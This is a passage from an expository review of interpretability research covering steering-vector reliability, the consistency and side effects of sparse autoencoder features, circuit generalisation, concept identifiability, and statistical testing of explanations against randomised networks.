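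Two properties of the training examples predicted which datasets steering would fail on. One was *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual activation differences used to compute it. Datasets with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

The other was how well the steering direction separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index

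$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two groups' average positions along the direction and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their spreads. If the averages are 1 and −1, a spread of 0.5 in both groups gives $d' = 4$, with almost no overlap. A spread of 2 gives $d' = 1$, and the groups overlap heavily. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports that agreement and separation are statistically significant predictors of steering success.

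Braun and colleagues point out that low agreement could mean either that the model does not represent the behaviour along one direction or that the training examples are too poor to reveal the direction it does use. Their evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions given to one model.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a consistent steering effect either, because agreement and separation are both measured on activations before the later layers process them. In the small network, suppose every training pair differs by exactly 1 in $f$ and in nothing else. Agreement is then perfect, and separation is too if $f$ is always 0 in one group and 1 in the other. The steering vector still lowers the output on the third paraphrase, because a later neuron reverses the effect of $f$.

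### Consistency and collateral changes in dictionary features

The same question applies to sparse autoencoder features, whose effects researchers can check for consistency without choosing an intended answer. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan added its direction at strength 1 to the last token of short Wikipedia passages and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were random, and some activated it barely or not at all. These inputs vary much more than paraphrases of one prompt.

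If $\Delta_i$ is the change in token scores on passage $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over $n$ passages, the feature's consistency, which Duan calls stability, is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta).$$

A second version uses the absolute value of each cosine, so an effect in exactly the opposite direction also counts as consistent. For the changes +2, +2 and −1, the cosines with the average are 1, 1 and −1. The signed version gives 1/3, but the absolute version gives the maximum score of 1 even though the third change is in the opposite direction.

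The score also depends on the number of passages. If all the changes have the same size, and $r$ is the average cosine between the changes on two different passages, then

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) r}.$$

Two changes at right angles have $r = 0$ but $S = 0.71$, because each change makes up half of the average. With 256 passages, $S$ is only 0.06 for unrelated changes.

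Duan's measure of side effects, *collateral spread*, uses a second sparse autoencoder at a later layer. It counts how many of a fixed set of later features change by more than 0.05, and divides the count by the size of the effect on the token scores:

$$\text{collateral per effect} = \frac{\text{average number of later features moved}}{\text{average length of } \Delta_i}.$$

For example, one group of GPT-2 features moved 12.1 later features on average. Their effect had a length of 3.52, so they moved about 3.5 features per unit of effect.

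Duan wanted to predict both measures without intervening, using statistics such as how often a feature is active and how close its direction is to others in the dictionary. A regression on some of the features predicted which of the remaining ones would be both consistent and low in collateral. Duan then compared the features with the best and worst predictions on new passages, with 25 to 32 features in each group. Consistency here is the absolute version:

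| Model | Consistency, predicted best | Consistency, predicted worst | Collateral per effect, predicted best | Collateral per effect, predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The features predicted to score best were significantly better on both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Pythia they were better only on consistency, and in Gemma and Llama only on collateral. Duan does not report how the two measures correlate across features, but these results give no reason to assume that a consistent feature is also specific. They don't show that the measures are independent either, because the regression may have predicted one of them badly. In Gemma, for instance, it could hardly predict absolute consistency.

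The results differed more between models than between the groups. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the signed and absolute scores were nearly identical, so few effects pointed against the average. In Gemma, the signed scores were only about 0.07 to 0.10 on 256 passages, barely above the 0.06 that unrelated changes would give. The absolute scores were about twice as high or more, so a substantial share of the effects pointed against the average.

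High agreement scores can also be misleading, because adding the same amount to every token's logit would count as agreement between passages even though it changes none of the probabilities.

The best single predictor also differed between models:

| Model | Best predictor of side effects | What it predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Similarity to the nearest directions in the dictionary | Later features moved | 0.47 |
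| Pythia-70M | Size of the feature's direct effect on token scores | Later features moved | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the feature's encoder vector | Signed consistency | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Size of the feature's direct effect on token scores | Later features moved | 0.46 |

Each of these predictors accounted for only about 12% to 22% of the variation in ranks. Combining them worked better, giving correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 for signed consistency. When Duan used a dictionary four times as large for Llama, the regression still made useful predictions, but the features it selected were no longer significantly better on either main measure. A researcher can use this method to choose promising features to test, but cannot carry over a rule such as "avoid crowded directions" from one model to another.

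### Features for facts and features for operations

Duan added the feature to many passages where it was inactive, which might explain some of the inconsistency. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features only where they were active. They used three types of sparse autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features, at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they compared how removing it changed token scores on up to 64 inputs.

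They expected the consistency of a feature's effects to depend on what the feature does. They distinguished *value-like* features, which are tied to a piece of information such as the country a city is in, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. They took value-like features from the city and country questions in RAVEL. For pointer-like features, they looked for ones active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as repeating a sequence of random words, applying a made-up rule, or translating a word after seeing a few examples.

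They counted a feature's effects as having one consistent direction if, among other conditions, the average cosine between the effects on two different inputs was at least 0.80. They also looked for weaker structure, in which the effects vary but stay within a few directions:

| Features | Number with enough data | One consistent direction | Structure in a few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, standard ReLU autoencoder | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14.0%) |
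| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36.3%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30.3%) |
| Pointer-like, all three types | 239 | 3 | 3 (1.3%) |

The last row counts a feature once for each task it was selected for, which gives 239 cases. Of these, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the method's categories.

A single consistent direction was rare in both groups. The value-like features together had one in 0.2% of cases (25 of 10,632). This rate is lower than among the pointer-like features, though the latter's three cases are too few for a firm comparison. The two groups differed mainly in the weaker kind of structure. Removing a feature for France might change the scores of countries in one prompt and of languages in another, spreading its effects over several directions.

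The threshold, an average cosine of 0.80, is demanding. By the formula above, it corresponds to a score of about 0.89 on Duan's measure, slightly higher than the average for the most consistent group of Pythia features. Hoang and colleagues also ignore the size of each effect when they compare directions, and they include any input where the effect is not numerically zero. Some of the apparent inconsistency could therefore come from inputs where removing the feature has little effect.

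The pointer-like features mattered as a group despite their inconsistent effects. In one task, the model had to find a group of words in the prompt and give the label that went with it. Removing the nine TopK features selected for this task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples the model normally answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing the controls in all twelve combinations of task and autoencoder, although the difference was small for repeating random words with the ReLU autoencoder (95.7% against 98.3%). These tests removed the features together, so they don't show that each one matters.

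### A circuit on new prompt templates

Researchers often find a circuit using sentences built from a few templates, so it may fail on sentences with the same meaning but a different form. The evidence is mixed for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for name position in the residual stream that also worked on sentences with new wording, so it evidently does not depend on the exact sentences used to find it. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found ordinary inputs on which the published circuit failed.

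These results are compatible, because one is an average over many sentences and the other comes from a search for the worst cases. They also test different things, and a signal can keep its role on a new template even if the circuit needs additional components there.

Mean ablation replaces activations outside a circuit with their averages over a set of sentences. These averages keep what the sentences share, so the circuit can look more dependent on their template than the model is. If the sentences all begin with two names and a new template puts the names later, the averages may supply the wrong positions, and the circuit may fail even though the model still uses it. Researchers can distinguish this from a real change of mechanism by recomputing the averages for the new template and comparing the circuit with the full model on the same sentences.

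### A badly chosen feature or a role that depends on context

An inconsistent effect may mean that the researcher chose the wrong feature. If a vector for honesty makes a model more honest when the honest answer is B but less honest when it is A, the vector probably contains something about answer letters, which are unrelated to honesty. The results on directional agreement support this explanation, since vectors reversed more often when the training differences used to build them pointed in scattered directions. Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the examples or in how they define the behaviour.

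The other response is that a well-chosen feature can have a causal role that depends on context. Take a feature $f$ for copying and a prompt that contains either "apple" ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) or "car" ($a = 0$, $b = 1$):

$$y_{\text{apple}} = \max(0,\ f + a - 1), \qquad y_{\text{car}} = \max(0,\ f + b - 1).$$

Raising $f$ from 0 to 1 changes the two scores by (1, 0) on the first prompt and by (0, 1) on the second. The effect is the same on both prompts if we describe it as raising the score of the word in the prompt by 1. If we instead describe it by which particular word's score changes, the cosine between the two effects is 0 and the feature looks completely inconsistent.

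Hoang and colleagues suggest this explanation for their pointer-like features. Their comparison of token scores can't confirm it, because the changes would also look diffuse if the features had no stable role. A more direct test would remove one feature at a time and measure how the correct answer's score changes relative to the alternatives on each input. If this relative score fell nearly every time, whatever the correct answer was, the feature would have a stable role. If it fell on some inputs and rose on others, the inconsistency would remain.

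A researcher can test two competing explanations for a feature whose effect reverses, like $f$ in the politeness network. If the feature was badly chosen, another direction should have the intended effect on new prompts at the same strength, without reversals or additional side effects. If the feature's role depends on context, the researcher should be able to name the property of the prompt that matters and change the effect by changing only that property. For example, changing $c$ from 0 to 1 should turn an effect of +2 into −1. The researcher has to choose the property before testing it on new prompts, because a conditional claim with enough exceptions can fit any set of past results.

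Both predictions can be correct. In the politeness network, adding 1 to $f$ and subtracting 1 from $c$ leaves $u$ unchanged and raises the output by 2 on every paraphrase. This direction has a more consistent effect than $f$ alone, but it also makes the network represent the request as less formal. If formality affects nothing else, the new direction is a better way to control politeness. But if later layers also use formality to choose the length of the answer, the new direction is less specific, because it can also change the answer's length. In that case, "$f$ raises politeness unless the request is already formal" describes the network more accurately.

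## Assumptions and tests that reduce the number of candidate explanations

Researchers can reduce the number of candidate explanations with better data, stronger assumptions or stricter tests. How far they need to narrow the candidates depends on what they want the explanation for. For example, the best direction for controlling a network's politeness may not be the best description of how the network produces it, so two explanations can both be worth keeping.

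### Whether one explanation is necessary

On the pragmatic view developed by the philosophers William James and John Dewey, two theories are equivalent if they lead to the same predictions and interventions. Méloux and colleagues, who found about 45,500 explanations of one XOR network, consider whether this view makes their result harmless. If an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network, it doesn't matter that others would do so equally well. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a version of this view in a 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge their progress by results on those tasks instead of by internal measures such as reconstruction error.

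Explanatory pluralists hold that the world is too complex for a single explanation. Several explanations can coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. For example, one explanation of why GPT-2 answers "Mary" can name attention heads and another can describe an algorithm, without contradicting each other. Méloux and colleagues therefore count two explanations as conflicting only if they address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Even this definition may count too many explanations as conflicting, since a network can compute a value in one layer and copy it in the next, so two explanations can place the value in different layers and both be correct.

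They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two posit different basic quantities but predict the same motions. For a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, they start from

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2,$$

where $x$ is the position, $v$ the velocity and $p$ the momentum. The Lagrangian rule gives $ma = -kx$ for the acceleration $a$. The Hamiltonian rules give two equations, $v = p/m$ and $dp/dt = -kx$, which combine into $ma = -kx$ again. Because $p = mv$, we can translate every state of the weight, and every push on it, from one formulation to the other and back. No experiment can favour either, and a physicist can use whichever is more convenient.

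Rival algorithms for a network may not have such a translation. For example, suppose the two algorithms for "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" get a base input where only Q is true and a source input where only P is true. In the algorithm that stores "P and Q" and "Q and R", both stored values are false on both inputs, so no swap can change its answer from false. The algorithm that stores Q and "P or R" changes its answer to true if we swap in "P or R" from the source. The two algorithms therefore conflict, although testing them on a network requires an alignment map.

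Narrowing down the candidate explanations matters in practice because an explanation that works on the tested cases may fail under conditions nobody has tested. Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a chosen task supports a conclusion about the ultimate goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. They cite edits to a model's facts that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes on sparse autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data.

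Researchers don't always need to narrow the candidates to a single explanation, as long as the remaining ones agree wherever someone will rely on them. In the network $y = h_1 + \max(0, h_2)$, the steering vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 5) all work when $h_2 = 2$, but (0, 1, 0) fails when $h_2 = -2$. A researcher who will steer on both kinds of input has to rule out (0, 1, 0) but doesn't need to choose between the other two.

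### Stating what was measured and what remains open

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state three things with every causal claim about a network: the *estimand*, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question; the class of interventions the claim covers; and the equivalence class of explanations that remain consistent with the evidence.

The equivalence class depends on the available experiments. In one of their examples, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised. A person can tell them apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or picking them up.

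Suppose a researcher claims that a certain direction in a model's activations causes refusal. This claim can have three meanings, one for each level of evidence. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the activation, $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ the value the researcher replaces it with, and $y$ whether the model refuses. The notation "do" marks a deliberate intervention, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

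| Level | Quantity sought | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | $p(y \mid \mathbf{h})$ compared with $p(y)$ | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | Whether the model uses this information, or an earlier feature causes both |
| Intervention | $p(y \mid \text{do}(\mathbf{h} := \tilde{\mathbf{h}}))$ compared with $p(y)$ | Intervening here changes the refusal rate under the tested conditions | Whether other directions do the same, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
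| Counterfactual | The value of $y$ on one jailbroken prompt if $\mathbf{h}$ had been $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ | This change would have made the model refuse this prompt | Whether it would work on any other prompt |

Suppose adding the direction raises the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts from 40% to 70%. The estimand is the change in the refusal rate, and the intervention class is adding this vector at one layer and one strength. The equivalence class includes every other vector that would raise the rate by 30 percentage points. The result would be the same if 60 answers changed to refusals, or if 80 did and 20 refusals changed to answers.

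Joshi and colleagues would want more evidence to show that the direction is the model's own variable for refusal. The effect should carry over to other kinds of prompts and come from a limited part of the activations. Ideally, interventions on the direction should also combine with the model's other computations in the way an algorithm predicts.

Different uses may tolerate different amounts of ambiguity. A two-category classifier should work equally well if an invertible linear map mixes the features. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing one piece of knowledge may need the individual feature. These ideas are starting points for research, and it is still unclear how much ambiguity reliable steering can tolerate in practice.

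A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could interpret about half as asserting more than the evidence supported. The study classified claims partly by their verbs, treating "encodes", for example, as potentially causal. Researchers may use such verbs by convention, so the study shows that the wording is often ambiguous, not that half of the findings are wrong.

Stating claims this way takes little effort and makes it easier to notice several candidate explanations, side effects and inconsistent effects, but it doesn't remove them. Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the framework can predict which claims about language models will fail in new conditions.

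### Data in which concepts vary separately

Assuming sparsity can reduce the number of candidate explanations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes an activation as a sum of directions from a list of $M$, with at most $K$ of them active on any input. If the overlap between directions is sufficiently controlled and few are active, one can recover their strengths from the activation.

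The list itself may not be unique when $M$ and $K$ can vary. For example, one of the two dictionaries for coloured shapes has $M = 6$ and $K = 2$, and the other has $M = 9$ and $K = 1$. A researcher who doesn't know $M$ or $K$ needs a criterion besides sparsity to choose between them.

Data that show how concepts change can reduce the number of candidate explanations. A *sparse shift autoencoder* learns from the differences between the activations of paired inputs, and describes each difference with as few directions as possible. The researcher doesn't have to know which concepts, or how many, differ between the paired inputs.

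Suppose sentiment has the direction (1, 0) and topic has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Pairs that differ only in sentiment have differences that are multiples of (1, 0), and those that differ only in topic have multiples of (0.6, 0.8). If other pairs differ in both by varying amounts, their differences point in many directions. For instance, raising sentiment by 2 and topic by 1 gives (2.6, 0.8), while lowering sentiment by 1 and raising topic by 1 gives (−0.4, 0.8). Only the two single-concept directions recur often, so with enough pairs they give the sparsest description of the differences.

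If its assumptions hold, the method identifies the concepts up to their order and scale. For example, the researcher gets one direction for sentiment and another for topic, but still has to find out which is which and how large a step along each counts as one unit.

If sentiment and topic always change together by the same amount, every difference is a multiple of (1.6, 0.8). A single feature then describes all the data perfectly, and adding more pairs of the same kind cannot separate sentiment from topic. Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic as their example of this limit. To separate the two, the researcher has to find or write sentences in which one changes without the other.

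If a method identifies concepts only up to a linear mixture, one learned coordinate may combine sentiment and topic, so changing it changes both. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) treats identification up to a linear mixture as insufficient for steering and proves a stronger guarantee that leaves only the concepts' order and scale undetermined.

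Agreement between training runs does not show that a representation corresponds to a component of the process that generated the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls a representation statistically identifiable if training always produces it, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability also requires this correspondence to the data-generating process. A feature that combines sentiment and topic could recur in every run without meeting this requirement.

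In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested sparse shift autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often certain values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. For each concept, they found the feature most strongly correlated with it, then averaged these correlations across concepts.

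Sparse shift autoencoders did best or nearly best among the methods that don't use labels. Probes trained on labelled examples did even better, except when the concepts were almost perfectly correlated. Probes are therefore usually the better choice for a researcher who already knows which concepts to look for.

Mueller and colleagues report that the score for sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady even when two concepts were perfectly correlated in the training data, and say that the theory predicts this. But they note that no method can separate perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions. A steady score doesn't prove that the concepts are separate. For example, a feature that adds two yes-or-no concepts has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each if the concepts are independent and equally common in the test data.

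Most features of the tested autoencoders were sensitive to only one concept, yet steering with the top feature for one concept often changed several other concepts. It generally took about ten features to predict a concept as well as possible.

The effects of different features seldom interacted, but this doesn't show that each feature is specific to one concept. Suppose one feature changes sentiment and tense by (2, 1), another changes them by (1, 2), and both together change them by (3, 3). The effects add without interacting, yet each feature changes both concepts.

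Varied pairs therefore address the problem of several candidates, but they require data in which the concepts vary separately. They have helped researchers find concepts in language models, though Mueller and colleagues' results give little reason to expect steering to be specific. The guarantee also doesn't cover inconsistent effects, because later layers can still respond differently to the same direction on different prompts.

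### When a block of features keeps its meaning

If a concept takes about ten features, a researcher can treat them as one block and stop asking what each feature means. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) gives a simple setting in which the data determine a block but not its coordinates. Each task $t$ produces labels from inputs $\mathbf{x}$ by

$$y = (U\boldsymbol{\beta}_t) \cdot \mathbf{x} + \text{noise},$$

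where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the concept subspace, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}_t$ says how much the task uses each of them. If the inputs vary in every direction and the noise is unrelated to them, enough data will determine the product $U\boldsymbol{\beta}_t$ for each task. Suppose two tasks give (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). These span the plane of the first two coordinates, so that plane must be part of the subspace. But if we rotate the axes within the subspace and adjust each $\boldsymbol{\beta}_t$ to match, every prediction stays the same. The data identify the subspace, and nothing in them favours one set of axes.

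*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) examines whether interventions on a learned block keep their meaning when the block's coordinates change. Suppose a block stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and represents a concept as their sum. Another network might store $a + b$ and $a - b$ instead. To set the concept to 5, we insert a pair that adds up to 5 in the first network and a pair whose first number is 5 in the second, so the two interventions have the same meaning even though the coordinates differ.

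Mixing two blocks is different. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are yes-or-no concepts with one coordinate each, and we re-express them as

$$y_1 = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2.$$

This loses no information, but setting $x_1$ to 0 now requires setting $y_1$ to the current value of $y_2$ rather than to a fixed value. Reading $x_1$ requires both coordinates, and reading $x_2$ requires one of them, so the concepts no longer have separate blocks of coordinates.

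By the theorem, a change of coordinates preserves every causal abstraction built on a given set of blocks if it applies an invertible map to each block separately and then optionally rearranges the coordinates. The researcher also has to keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may leave a particular one intact.

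Intervening on whole planes instead of single directions could make some of the disagreement between sparse autoencoders harmless. If two training runs divide the same plane along different directions, researchers could intervene on the whole plane in both and get the same result. They would first have to show that the plane represents one concept and that no other concept shares it.

The theorem assumes that this work is already done. It takes the blocks as known, the abstraction as exact and the models as deterministic, and it covers only interventions that set a whole block to a fixed value. It doesn't cover ordinary steering, which adds a vector to the existing value. If several values of a block correspond to the same higher-level value, the researcher also needs a rule for choosing which one to insert.

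The only experiment used small autoencoders trained on artificial data that matched their design. Zaghw and colleagues trained one reference model and ten others, then excluded six of the ten for reconstructing the data badly. They set a concept in the reference model and translated the edit into the remaining four. The edited outputs were close to the correct ones, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, but the researchers had used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts. Nobody has yet shown that the result helps with a language model. The result reduces the number of candidates by showing which differences between them don't matter, but it assumes that the blocks are already specific.

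### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some significantly predicted the emotional situations by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. They think the deeper cause is that the usual questions about networks have no unique answer, and that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates.

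A researcher would begin by choosing a set of questions about the network, a class of allowed explanations and a measure of error $D$. The score of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the questions $q$:

$$L(e) = \operatorname{average}_q\, D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big).$$

The answer is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest score, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. People with different purposes can choose different questions, as pluralists would want. But once they have chosen a question, the best explanation depends only on the network and the task.

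Take a network with $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$ and an input on which both neurons equal 1. Three explanations give these answers:

| Question | Network | "Only $h_1$ matters" | "Only $h_2$ matters" | "The larger one matters" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What is it if $h_1$ is set to 0? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What is it if $h_2$ is set to 0? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the researcher asks only for the output, all three explanations are always right. If the researcher asks all three questions, each explanation that mentions a single neuron is wrong a third of the time. But if we also allow the explanation "add the neurons and cap the total at 1", it ties with the maximum. We could break the tie by setting both neurons to 0.5, which gives 0.5 for the maximum and 1 for the capped sum.

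Asking more varied questions and considering a smaller class of explanations can both reduce the number of candidates. However, more questions require more experiments, and a class that is too small may leave out the right explanation. The researcher can also ask about side effects or particular kinds of prompt. Because the score is an average, the researcher should report results for rare kinds of prompt separately.

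Méloux and colleagues also propose comparing each explanation with a *null model*, a version of the network without the computation that the explanation describes. For example, the researcher can randomise the weights, run the same interpretability method and record how well its explanation scores. After $B$ repetitions, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

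One test compares probes on a trained model with probes on randomised versions of it. In BERT, an older language model, probes trained on film reviews predicted sentiment better than guessing at every layer, but they were not distinguishable at any layer from probes on 20 randomised versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. In a test on Pythia-160M that randomised everything except the token embeddings, probes on the last layers of the trained model predicted the locations of places better than probes on the randomised versions did.

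The test therefore removes some doubtful findings about language models. But with 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and if even one random network does as well as the trained model, the p-value rises to 0.095. Failing the test is thus weak evidence that the trained model has learned nothing about sentiment. A researcher who tested 12 layers and divided the usual 0.05 threshold by 12 would need at least 239 random networks. If the method requires training a new sparse autoencoder each time, that could take a great deal of computation.

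Beating random networks is also a very low bar, as Méloux and colleagues say. The test can't distinguish between two explanations that both pass it, so they want researchers to compare explanations with meaningful alternatives too. In the probe experiments, the test measured only whether information was present, not whether the model used it.

For the choice between candidates, they recommend reporting uncertainty. One option is to give each explanation a starting probability and update it as the evidence comes in:

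$$\text{updated probability} \propto \text{probability of the evidence under the explanation} \times \text{starting probability}.$$

Suppose two circuits predict every observation equally well, and a researcher starts by thinking the smaller one is three times as likely as the larger one. After a million observations, the ratio is still three to one, because it reflects the researcher's preference for small circuits. Reporting the starting probabilities lets readers see this. Méloux and colleagues outline this approach but don't try it on a network.

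It is easier to rerun a discovery method on new samples and report how much the circuits vary, but this can underestimate the uncertainty. If two circuits fit equally well and the method always selects the smaller one, the researcher will see no variation.
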